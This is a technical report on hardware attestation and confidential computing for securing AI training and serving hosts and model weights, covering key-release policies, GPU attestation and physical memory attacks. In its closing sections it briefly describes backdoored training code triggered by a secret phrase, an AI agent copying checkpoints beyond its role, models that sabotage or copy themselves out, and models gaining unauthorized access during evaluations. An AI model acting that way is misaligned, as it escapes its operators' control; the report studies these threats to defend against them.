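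Version 1.1.0 of the tool supplies the missing value, but installing it doesn't change existing KMS policies, so each customer also has to add the PCR12 condition to them.

Turning on Secure Boot and checking PCR7 also closes the gap, because the boot code then ignores added command-line text. The expected PCR7 value must come from a boot with Secure Boot on, since a value recorded with it off only confirms that it is still off. The instructions for AWS's sample application tell users to add conditions for PCR4 and PCR7. Using only those two conditions for an attestable image with Secure Boot off would leave the gap open.

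### Google's and Azure's routes

KMS both checks the evidence and releases the key. At Google and Microsoft, one service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, and another decides what the token's holder may access.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMs covered | VMs with NitroTPM, including GPU VMs | Confidential VMs | Confidential VMs |
| Who checks the evidence | KMS | Google Cloud Attestation or another verifier | Microsoft Azure Attestation or a compatible service |
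| What the policy compares | Role and register values | Statements in the token | Statements in the token |
| What the VM receives | A data key | Access to the protected resource | The stored key itself |

On Google Cloud, the VM sends a vTPM quote to Google Cloud Attestation and receives a token. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* says a workload identity pool often makes the access decision. The pool accepts outside identities and gives them permissions in the customer's account. The training company would configure the pool to grant use of the checkpoint key only for tokens that match the company's rules.

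Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Google's own verifier only to customers whose "trust model allows it", since Google would be judging evidence from its own machines. Customers can instead write a verifier or use Intel's. In June 2026, the certificate company DigiCert introduced a service that acts as a third-party root of trust for confidential computing on Google Cloud (Lagonsin, 2026, *DigiCert launches trust checks for Google Cloud workloads*).

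In Azure, the customer creates an exportable key in Key Vault, protected by a hardware security module, and attaches a release policy at creation. The VM gets a token from Microsoft Azure Attestation and presents it to Key Vault, which encrypts the key with a temporary vTPM key named in the token.

Microsoft's sample policy checks which service issued the token, that the VM runs on a genuine AMD processor with memory encryption, and that the VM is a compliant Azure confidential VM. None of these conditions identifies the training image, so any compliant VM whose identity has permission to request the key would receive it. The company could also require Secure Boot and an up-to-date revocation list, both of which appear in the sample token. But the sample token lists PCR0 to PCR7 without their values, so a policy based on it couldn't distinguish the approved image from another Ubuntu image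 with the same settings.

Microsoft's tokens are valid for eight hours. If an intruder takes over the VM an hour after it gets a token, Key Vault may keep accepting that token for seven more hours.

### Sealing a secret inside one VM

A VM can also seal a secret to its own vTPM instead of requesting it from a key service. No outside verifier takes part, so the VM can start even when the network is down.

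Sealing works well for the disk key of a VM that restarts in place. It is a poor choice for the checkpoint key, because only the vTPM that sealed a secret can unseal it, and a replacement node made from the same image has a different vTPM. Each kernel update also requires resealing the key on every node, whereas a key service needs one policy change.

The operator has no central way to withdraw a sealed secret. If the approved kernel is later found to have a flaw, an intruder can keep booting it on that VM, and the vTPM will keep returning the secret. With attestation, the operator can remove that kernel's measurement from the policy, and the next key request from a VM running it will fail.

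### Proof of Cloud: where the machine is

Encrypting the reply for the attested VM prevents a relay from decrypting the secret, but the secret could still go to a confidential VM in the wrong place. A processor can itself sign evidence about a confidential VM, but this evidence identifies a genuine chip and not its location. An attacker could own the machine and attack its hardware. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks that use equipment costing under $1,000, and Intel and AMD exclude this type of attack from their security guarantees.

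A verifier might also ask for TPM evidence from a known cloud. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker runs the confidential VM on a server at home and forwards the TPM requests to an honest cloud server. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but they come from different machines. Comparing boot measurements doesn't reliably expose this, because two servers with the same software produce the same register values.

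The *Proof of Cloud* design links the two pieces of evidence. On a bare-metal server, it works as follows:

1. Intel's measured-launch feature records the hypervisor, the vTPM program and a small attestation agent in PCR17 and PCR18 of the server's physical TPM.
2. The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold approved values.
3. The physical TPM, which has a certificate from the cloud provider, signs a hash of the vTPM's public key.
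4. The confidential VM puts the same hash into its processor-signed report.
5. The verifier checks that both pieces of evidence are fresh, that the hashes match, and that the processor and the vTPM recorded the same boot. It also checks that the physical TPM's certificate comes from the provider.

If the attacker's home server uses its own vTPM, that vTPM's key has no signature from a TPM certified by the provider. If the home server instead forwards requests to a cloud server, the cloud server needs host software that relays requests from outside. Installing that software changes PCR17 or PCR18, which locks the attestation key. The defense therefore depends on the approved host software never forwarding such requests. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and BIOS to be open source so that outsiders can check them.

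The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers with Intel processors. They found that it added little enough time to ordinary attestation for the check to be repeated periodically while a VM runs. They also formally proved that an attacker who controls all the host's software cannot make the verifier accept evidence from two different machines.

The proof assumes that the chips are genuine, the hardware has no unknown flaws, and the provider doesn't physically attack its own servers. The researchers argue that if a provider did attack its servers, the harm to its reputation would outweigh anything it could gain. That argument is reasonable for most commercial training, but less so if a government can compel the provider to cooperate.

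The guarantee is weaker on ordinary rented confidential VMs, where the provider runs the vTPM and the customer can't inspect the host. The design also doesn't yet work with AMD processors, because their attestation reports lack the registers needed to compare later boot stages.

### Who may change the key policy

Anyone who can edit the key policy can get the checkpoint key without defeating attestation, either by adding their own image's measurements to the policy or by deleting its conditions.

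According to AWS, a KMS key created without a policy gets a default one that gives the owning account full access, including decryption. Adding a statement that requires specific register values doesn't remove that access. AWS suggests changing the broad statement so that it permits everything except decryption. Administrators then can't simply request the checkpoint key, but they can still edit the policy, so permission to edit it also needs to be restricted.

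AWS's sample application doesn't separate the two parties' responsibilities, as its instructions state. The role it gives the VM includes permission to change the key policy, so an intruder in that VM could give any machine access to the key. This makes the sample's permissions unsuitable for production.

It is safer to keep the key in a separate account that neither the training staff nor the image builders control. An automated process proposes new register values after each build, and a second person compares them with the build record. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* notes that the register values also appear in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, so an auditor can see which boot state each request came from.

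Google's and Azure's policies have the same weakness. NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers in attested VMs, and urged Google to advise customers on managing identity pool settings and service account permissions securely. Azure customers can mark a release policy immutable, but the one in Microsoft's example isn't. A rogue administrator can't loosen an immutable policy. But if the policy names a particular boot state, the company needs a new key for every new image and has to re-encrypt any old checkpoints it wants to keep using.

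### If the verifier fails during a cluster restart

After a power failure, every node in a training cluster may request the checkpoint key within a few minutes. If KMS is unreachable, or someone has entered a wrong register value, none of them can load the checkpoint. An idle cluster of 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each costs $24,000 an hour, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI clusters have almost no slack, so widespread attestation failures can stop an entire cluster.

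Releasing the key without a check during an outage would be a mistake, because an attacker could then cause an outage to get the key. The company can prepare in other ways:

- Update the key policy in the same stages as a baseline, starting with one test node.
- Have nodes retry after random delays, so that they don't overload the service when it returns.
- Accept evidence checked in more than one region. One of Microsoft's sample policies lists attestation services in two regions.
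- Store a second copy of each data key under a recovery key that two people must approve using.

The recovery key bypasses attestation, so each use should trigger an alert and a review. An Azure token obtained before the outage probably won't help a restarted VM, because it specifies a temporary vTPM key that the VM may no longer have.

### A released key cannot be called back

Changing the policy blocks future key requests but does not affect a key already in a VM's memory. An intruder who breaks into an approved VM after it starts can copy that key. They can also request more keys, because the registers still hold the measurements from the approved boot.

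The company can limit this with a register that the boot process leaves at zero. The policy allows decryption only while that register is zero but lets the VM generate new data keys at any time. Once a node has loaded its starting checkpoint, its software adds a measurement to the register. The node can then save new checkpoints but can't use KMS to decrypt old ones until it restarts. PCR16 and PCR23 are unsuitable because software can reset them. The method fails if the intruder can restart the VM and act before the software adds the measurement.

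A separate data key for each checkpoint limits the damage further, since a stolen data key opens only one checkpoint. On Azure, the stored key itself leaves Key Vault, and anyone who steals it can decrypt everything encrypted with it, so Azure customers should create a separate key for each training run.

After a break-in, the company should remove the affected image from the policy and assume that every checkpoint whose key the VM could obtain has been exposed. Re-encrypting those checkpoints protects them from someone who has only the old keys, but not from an intruder who has already copied the files.

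## Extending verification to GPUs, management controllers and confidential virtual machines

The key policy for the training company's checkpoints covers the VM's boot programs and, through them, its filesystem. After a VM receives the key, it decrypts a checkpoint and copies the weights to its GPUs. Each GPU has its own processor and firmware, and some of that firmware sits in flash memory on the card, which the VM's boot record doesn't cover. The record also leaves out other parts of the host that the VM depends on:

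| Component | Why the VM's boot record misses it | Evidence that can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Some of its firmware is on the card | A report signed by the GPU |
| Network card | It starts from its own firmware, outside the VM | A report signed by the card |
| BMC | It belongs to the host and runs before the VM exists | The host's root of trust, which normally reports only to the provider |
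| Hypervisor | A VM cannot measure the software beneath it | The host chain; a confidential VM also limits what the hypervisor can read |

### How a device reports its own state

A cloud server contains parts from many suppliers, and a purchase contract doesn't show whether a network card still has its maker's firmware. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) therefore requires each device to have its own root of trust. The device gets a permanent identity key during manufacturing. That key certifies a separate attestation key, which signs reports about the device's firmware. The owner can replace the attestation key.

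The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard set of messages for requesting these reports. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier requests the device's certificates and follows them up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
2. It sends a fresh random number and asks for measurements.
3. The device signs the measurements together with that number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values.
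5. The two sides can then agree on keys to encrypt their later traffic.

Depending on the result, the server's policy can admit the device, limit its functions or block it. The verifier must query each device separately. A PCIe bridge, for example, may forward messages from a solid-state drive behind it without checking the drive. The verifier also needs a list of expected devices to detect any that never respond.

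### What the verifier checks on an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs follow this pattern. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of their confidential computing mode, the factory burns a secret identity key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, an unchangeable boot ROM loads and authenticates the first updatable firmware. Like Titan's keys, the GPU's attestation key depends on both a fused secret and the firmware's measurements.

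A verifier inside the VM then checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the GPU driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
3. It requests a signed report, which contains 64 measurements and identifies the driver version and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
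4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions.
5. It compares each measurement with the allowed values. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also shows whether the random number matched, whether the GPU's secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled. An operator should reject a GPU with debugging enabled.

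Firmware can match its reference measurements and still be out of date. The verifier downloads the reference files for whatever version the GPU reports, so an old, genuine version with a known flaw passes unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The result includes both version numbers, and the operator's policy should set a minimum for each.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a reply explained that these measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. A user in the thread reported loading a modified kernel module and still passing the check. A malicious driver could therefore copy weights from a VM whose GPU passes every test. The VM's own boot record has to cover the driver, for example with a filesystem hash in the measured boot file.

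Hardware repairs can also cause mismatches. NVIDIA warns that permanently disabling a faulty memory channel on its Hopper GPUs changes the measurements, and attestation then fails with drivers older than r550.127.05. The reference files identify many measurements only by a generic name and number, so an operator may need NVIDIA's help to distinguish a repair from an attack.

### Network cards and the BMC

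NVIDIA publishes reference values for some of its network hardware too. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, lists values for ConnectX-7 network cards and NVSwitch chips. According to the page, the ConnectX-7 has a root of trust and answers SPDM requests. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, stores a factory certificate in write-protected memory and has space for a customer's own certificates.

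Customers who rent a VM usually see only a virtual network interface, so they cannot request measurements from the physical card. They can protect their data by encrypting it inside the VM before it reaches the card. The operator of a bare-metal or self-managed server can request the card's measurements directly.

The BMC needs more care because it may be the component that checks all the others. The Open Compute Project allows the verifier to run in the main processor, in a trusted BMC or in an outside service. A compromised BMC acting as the verifier could approve altered firmware in any device. An outside service is safer because the BMC then only relays signed replies, as in Google's design.

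The security chips at Google, AWS and Microsoft check the BMC's firmware, but VM customers don't receive the results. An auditor can ask the provider which component does the check, whether it happens before the BMC starts and what blocks later changes to the firmware. A startup check can't detect an intruder who later takes over the running BMC with a stolen password.

### Google TPUs and AWS Trainium

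As of December 2026, Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium chips appear to have no public equivalent of NVIDIA's signed device reports and reference files. Titan can protect an accelerator as well as a host, but the results go to Google's internal systems.

AWS's attestation document shows which image a VM with AWS AI chips booted, but it doesn't include a measurement of the chips' firmware. Customers using either chip have to rely on the provider to check the firmware.

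### What a confidential VM changes

The hypervisor can read an ordinary VM's memory, including any key that a verifier has just released to the VM. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor also measures the VM's starting state and signs a report about it, so the customer can check what started without trusting the hypervisor.

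Rezabek and colleagues compare these measurements with TPM registers:

| What the measurement covers | TPM registers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM firmware | PCR0 | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware settings | PCR1, PCR7 | RTMR0 | None |
| Kernel, initrd and boot options | PCR2–5 | RTMR1 | None |
| Operating system programs | PCR8–15 | RTMR2 | None |

MRTD is fixed once the VM starts, while the RTMRs can be extended during boot, like PCRs. SEV-SNP measures only the launch, so it needs a vTPM or another mechanism to record later stages. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, lists an open-source tool that calculates the expected launch digest in advance.

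The VM can put 64 bytes of its own data in a TDX report, such as a hash of the verifier's random number and a public key. Software isolated by the processor signs the report. A chip-specific key certifies the signing key, and Intel certifies the chip-specific key. Anyone who stole the chip-specific key could certify their own signing key and use it to sign false reports.

The processor's measurement of the VM firmware fills a gap in ordinary cloud boot records, where PCR0 may hold only a version number or a constant. The customer still needs to know what the measured firmware does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that Google publishes its VM firmware files and signs their measurements but doesn't publish the source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the VM runs Google's firmware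 but can't rebuild that firmware from source.

The same post warns about ACPI tables, the hardware descriptions that the host passes to the VM. These tables can contain code that the guest's kernel executes, and researchers have used such code to reach a confidential VM's private memory. TDX firmware can measure the tables, but according to the post, Google publishes no signed reference values for them. A verifier that ignores these measurements could approve a VM with good firmware and a malicious table.

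Confidential VMs also still depend on the provider for some of their security. The host can stop a VM or refuse to start it. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that a TDX host cannot read a VM's memory directly but still shares physical hardware with the VM. Shared hardware can leak information through timing and other side effects.

### Where the vTPM runs

A confidential VM can still have a vTPM that the provider runs on the host. As with an ordinary VM, host software can then read the vTPM's secrets or change its registers.

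The alternative is to put the vTPM inside the protected area, in a small layer of software that has more privileges than the guest's kernel. On AMD processors, this layer runs at the highest of several privilege levels within the VM. COCONUT-SVSM and Microsoft's OpenHCL are two examples. It works in four steps:

1. The processor loads and measures the privileged layer, which contains the vTPM.
2. The layer starts the guest, whose boot programs record their measurements in the vTPM.
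3. The layer puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in the processor's signed report.
4. The verifier checks the report first, then uses that public key to check the vTPM's quote.

An intruder with administrator rights in the guest cannot rewrite the registers, because the guest's kernel has fewer privileges than the layer. The host cannot rewrite them either, because they are in encrypted memory.

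| | vTPM on the provider's host | vTPM inside the protected area |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change its registers | Host software | The privileged layer in the VM |
| Who could read its sealed secrets | Host software | The privileged layer in the VM |
| What the customer has to trust | The provider's host | The layer's code and the processor |

Azure uses the second design for its confidential VMs. According to the Ritual employee's post, the processor's report on Azure covers Microsoft's layer, and the vTPM covers the guest. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but customers cannot confirm that the running copy was built from it. The design protects secrets from the host, but customers still depend on Microsoft to supply a trustworthy layer.

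A vTPM on the host has one advantage for verification. TDX separately records the guest's boot, so a verifier can compare that record with the vTPM's. Rezabek and colleagues explain that this comparison doesn't work when a privileged layer sits between the host and the guest, because the two records then cover different software. However, a vTPM inside the protected area is clearly better for storing secrets.

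### Bringing GPUs into the protected area

A confidential VM needs a GPU that also blocks access by the host. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory. A study of this mode tested the GPU's control registers and found that 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero. The VM and GPU use SPDM to establish keys and encrypt the data they exchange.

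The researchers found that commands to the GPU were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was not. An attacker on the host could see which kinds of operations were happening, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers found no way to read model weights from this metadata, but they couldn't inspect NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which handles most of the transfers.

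A verifier has to check both the CPU and the GPUs before releasing a model key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a token-based key release similar to Azure's, except that the VM sends CPU and GPU evidence and gets the key only if all of it passes. The attestation service can send the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own verifier.

Intel runs a similar service for TDX, so a customer can have Intel check the CPU and NVIDIA check the GPU. NVIDIA warns that these measures don't fix vulnerabilities in the application or protect its network traffic. For example, a serving program that lets any client download the model's weights would still pass every check.

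### Eight GPUs and the switches between them

GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, usually through NVSwitch chips. On Hopper, using multiple GPUs confidentially required giving one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a more flexible arrangement on NVIDIA's B300, a newer Blackwell GPU. The host can divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different confidential VM.

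Yin and Wang ran two VMs with two GPUs each at the same time, and each VM detected only its own GPUs. In a two-GPU VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s. A software fault prevented a full test of a VM with all eight GPUs.

The VM can check each GPU's report and whether its links work, but it cannot verify Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up the GPU groups, or the routing tables in the switches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) confirms that Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs, which should limit what a misrouted message reveals. The customer still has to trust the host to connect the right GPUs and keep them connected.

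NVIDIA's newest attestation format includes an optional list of each GPU's connections to NVSwitches. A verifier can use this list to check that all the GPUs report the expected switches, but the list doesn't cover Fabric Manager's code. The verifier should also require a report from every GPU, because a good report from one provides no evidence about the others.

### Physical attacks on server memory

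Memory encryption protects a confidential VM from the host's software, but since September 2025 researchers have shown that cheap equipment can defeat it on current servers. All three attacks in the table below require physical access to the server's memory modules. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs, and TDX relies on SGX programs to sign its reports.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Result |
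|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key for signing false SGX reports |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected SGX memory; a backdoored AMD VM attested as genuine |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD VM |

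The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affects public cloud systems with DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025) explains that the attack doesn't directly apply to DDR5 or to TDX. Those limits are much less reassuring now, because another attack, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the memory in recent servers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted Intel's chip-specific attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They also defeated the newest AMD processors, which have a feature designed to hide encrypted memory from the host. Earlier estimates had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000.

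According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes, and the attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel. The Ritual employee's post gives about 15 minutes for the attack and under 45 minutes for WireTap. Either way, a dishonest technician could finish during a normal repair visit. An outsider would first have to get past the data center's guards and locks, so the risk is much greater for servers in small or unknown facilities than for those at a large cloud provider.

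The vendors don't plan to mitigate these attacks on existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and announces no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption.

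Intel (2025) recommends an integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors for attacks like Battering RAM. Intel also advises anyone who relies on attestation to check how well the platform is physically protected.

Later work suggests that physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. With that seed, an attacker could make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated. This is a reason for operators that still accept evidence from Milan servers to move their most valuable keys to newer hardware.

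### What a forged report would unlock

Suppose the training company releases its checkpoint key to any TDX VM that reports the approved measurements. An attacker extracts the attestation key from one server and uses it on an ordinary computer to sign a report containing those measurements. The signature is valid and the machine appears up to date, so the company sends the checkpoint key to a computer with no memory protection.

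The damage therefore extends beyond customers whose VMs ran on the attacked server to anyone whose policy accepts every genuine Intel chip. Chuang and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with AI software, passing NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer while their own workload ran without protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but the false CPU report removed the only evidence that the GPU belonged to that VM.

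Customers can reduce the risk by accepting only chips in known locations:

- They can list the individual processors they trust. A key stolen from any other processor is then useless.
- They can require separate evidence from the cloud provider's TPM, as in the Proof of Cloud design.
- They may eventually be able to use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement by an operator that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's post, the tools for it had not yet shipped.

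None of these measures helps if someone attacks a processor on the list. The provider's staff are in the best position to do that, so the customer must still rely on the provider's locks, staff checks and repair records. The AWS method in the checkpoint example doesn't depend on Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, because AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence, but the customer must trust AWS fully from the start.

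### The SL5 draft and newer hardware

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out security requirements for AI systems that the most capable states might attack. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on protection in the CPU, and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft calls for an accelerator that can independently block access by the host.

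The evidence supports both criticisms. The TEE.fail demonstration made the GPU's attestation useless by breaking only the CPU's. On the B300, the host also controls the connections between GPUs.

According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to every bus in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This should make the links between chips harder to tap, and it lets one protected area span more GPUs. However, the announced design still includes the CPU in the protected area, and encryption alone doesn't rule out physical attacks, since TEE.fail worked on encrypted memory. The public description of Rubin therefore doesn't settle either of the draft's objections.

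Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the CPU does not have to be trusted. Ascend-CC shows that dependence on the CPU is a design choice. Changing this in commercial chips would take years, and in their draft they urge AI companies to raise it with suppliers while new chips are still being designed.

### What protection costs in training and serving

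In two sets of measurements from 2026, confidential mode barely slowed the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The overhead comes from moving data, because the CPU and GPUs have to encrypt what they exchange.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a large model, tuned software | 4 B200 | About 1.5% |
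| The same model | 8 B200 | About 3% |
| The same model with short answers | 8 B200 | About 14% |
| Serving with unpatched software | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| Serving several models at full load, default settings | 1 B300 | 13–28% |
| Training in 16-bit precision | 8 B200 | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training in 8-bit precision | 8 B200 | 24% more time per step |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang. The large differences in serving slowdown are mostly due to software. Serving programs normally save time by copying data while the GPU calculates, but in confidential mode these copies run one at a time. On one B300 workload, turning off this overlap with a single setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. Operators should tune the software before deciding that confidential serving is too slow.

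Loading a model can also be slow. With default software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model into a B300 GPU in confidential mode. A loader designed for that mode took 8.4 seconds once warmed up. Loading time matters when a fleet restarts after an outage or adds machines to meet demand.

Both research teams work at companies that promote confidential computing (Confidential.ai and Phala), so they have an interest in reporting low figures. Still, both published their unfavorable results, and Asad and Grunseid compared the two modes on the same server with the same disks. Many of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

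Training overhead is harder to reduce because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. A 13 percent overhead would extend a 30-day job to about 34 days. The 13 percent estimate is for one server with eight GPUs, while large training runs use many servers.

The slowdown could be much greater between servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. The data has to go through the CPU instead, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB/s per GPU. They didn't measure training across servers. TDISP, a standard for admitting devices such as network cards to a confidential VM's protected area, could restore the direct route, but it wasn't yet available on the hardware and software they tested. Until someone measures a full cluster, an operator planning a large confidential training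 run should first test it on several servers.

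## What a passed boot check shows about a training or serving host

A pass from a remote verifier is evidence only that a machine holding a certain key loaded identified boot code in a known order at its last restart. The key's certificates identify the machine, the registers and event log identify the code, and the verifier's random number shows the reply is new.

A passed boot check is reliable only if the root of trust measures correctly and keeps its key secret, and the verifier's policy compares the right values. For example, an attacker who extracts an attestation key through TEE.fail can sign a report for a machine that never loaded the approved code. Verifiers whose policies left out PCR12 accepted VMs with an added kernel option.

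If the only evidence is that Secure Boot was on, an outsider doesn't even know which programs or versions the firmware loaded.

### Seven attacks on one training host

The training company's GPU VMs from the checkpoint example are a useful test case because they are better protected than most. Secure Boot is on, and the approved image keeps the GPU driver and training code in a hashed filesystem. The key service releases the checkpoint key only to VMs with the expected register values.

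| Attack | Result | Control that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced bootloader | Blocked if unsigned; recorded if it is an old signed version, and the key stays locked | An up-to-date dbx |
| Kernel exploit three weeks into a run | Missed | Prompt patching, run-time monitoring and restarts |
| Poisoned dataset | Missed | Records of where data came from, and screening before training |
| Altered weights in storage | Missed | A trusted hash that the software checks when it loads the weights |
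| Backdoor in signed training code | Recorded, but as approved code, so it passes | Independent code review |
| Weights copied with valid credentials | Missed | Two-person approval and limits on outbound data |
| AI agent misusing access it was given | Missed | Narrow permissions, isolation and human approval of serious actions |

An intruder who exploits the kernel weeks after boot changes only the running system, not the boot measurements, so an attestation quote requested after the break-in still passes.

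Boot measurements don't cover the disk that holds the training data. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned data as malicious code and require new data to stay in an isolated staging area until it passes automated detection and human review. They concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They therefore ask operators to record which detector version screened which data, so that operators can rescan old data when detection improves.

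If the company protects stored weights with authenticated encryption, which detects altered data during decryption, someone who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key can't edit a checkpoint unnoticed. They may still be able to replace it with an older, genuine checkpoint, so the loading software must get the expected checkpoint's hash from a place that storage administrators can't edit.

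Signed training code is a harder case because a malicious change can pass attestation even when attestation works as intended. Suppose a developer adds a few lines that train the model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase. The build produces a new PCR4 value, the usual process adds that value to the key policy, and every node passes attestation, so someone has to notice the lines before the build.

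Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its controls on code changes in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, its protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, it requires cryptographic signatures on changes, extra reviews of some changes, and a designated team for critical code.

The same report covers theft by people with valid credentials. An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 1 terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, which gives the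 company time to notice.

A boot check does little to prevent unauthorized use of a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took model weights. Every server that answered the contractors could have been running the approved software and could therefore have passed a boot check.

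An AI agent can misuse access in a similar way. Suppose the company lets an agent repair failed training jobs and gives it permission to read checkpoints. If the agent copies a checkpoint somewhere it shouldn't, it is still running from an approved image and using a valid role. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against hostile states to cover much of this threat and leave specific measures to later versions of the standard.

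After models gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out more specific rules for cybersecurity evaluations. By default, the model works in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Staff verify this configuration before every evaluation. Measured boot can help them verify it if the isolation settings are part of the measured image, but it doesn't check what the agent does within its permissions.

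### When the evidence is three weeks old

A verifier can request a new quote every minute, but it will get the same boot measurements until the machine restarts.

The age of the evidence can vary widely across a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. A node that replaced a broken one this morning has new evidence, while its neighbors may not have restarted since the run began. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recovery methods that repeat only the lost part of a training step, so the surviving nodes can continue. This saves computing time, but healthy nodes restart less often, so their evidence gets older.

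**Periodic restarts** are the simplest remedy. On the earlier example's cluster of 1,000 eight-GPU nodes, an idle hour costs $24,000. If a restart and checkpoint reload take half an hour, each restart costs $12,000. Over a 30-day run, four weekly restarts would cost $48,000 and take up 0.3 percent of the run, while daily restarts would cost about $350,000 and take up 2 percent.

A restart removes an intruder whose code is only in memory, and it reveals changes to the boot files. It doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. With weekly restarts, an intruder who arrives at a random time has three and a half days on average before the next restart, and copying the weights may take only minutes. Restarts are therefore better at limiting long-term spying and sabotage than at preventing theft.

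**Run-time measurement** adds evidence between restarts. Linux's IMA can record files as programs use them, though an intruder who controls the kernel can stop it. Firmware needs separate monitoring because some of its functions remain available after the operating system starts. In *Peacock*, Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) point out that Secure Boot checks signatures but doesn't monitor what firmware does afterwards.

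Peacock adds a module to the UEFI firmware that logs calls to the firmware's functions. A program in the operating system then packages the log with TPM evidence, and a server checks it. In tests, Peacock detected four real bootkits, including BlackLotus. The module has to be part of the firmware and load before any third-party components. The owner of a physical server could ask its supplier to include the module, but a VM customer can't add it to the provider's firmware.

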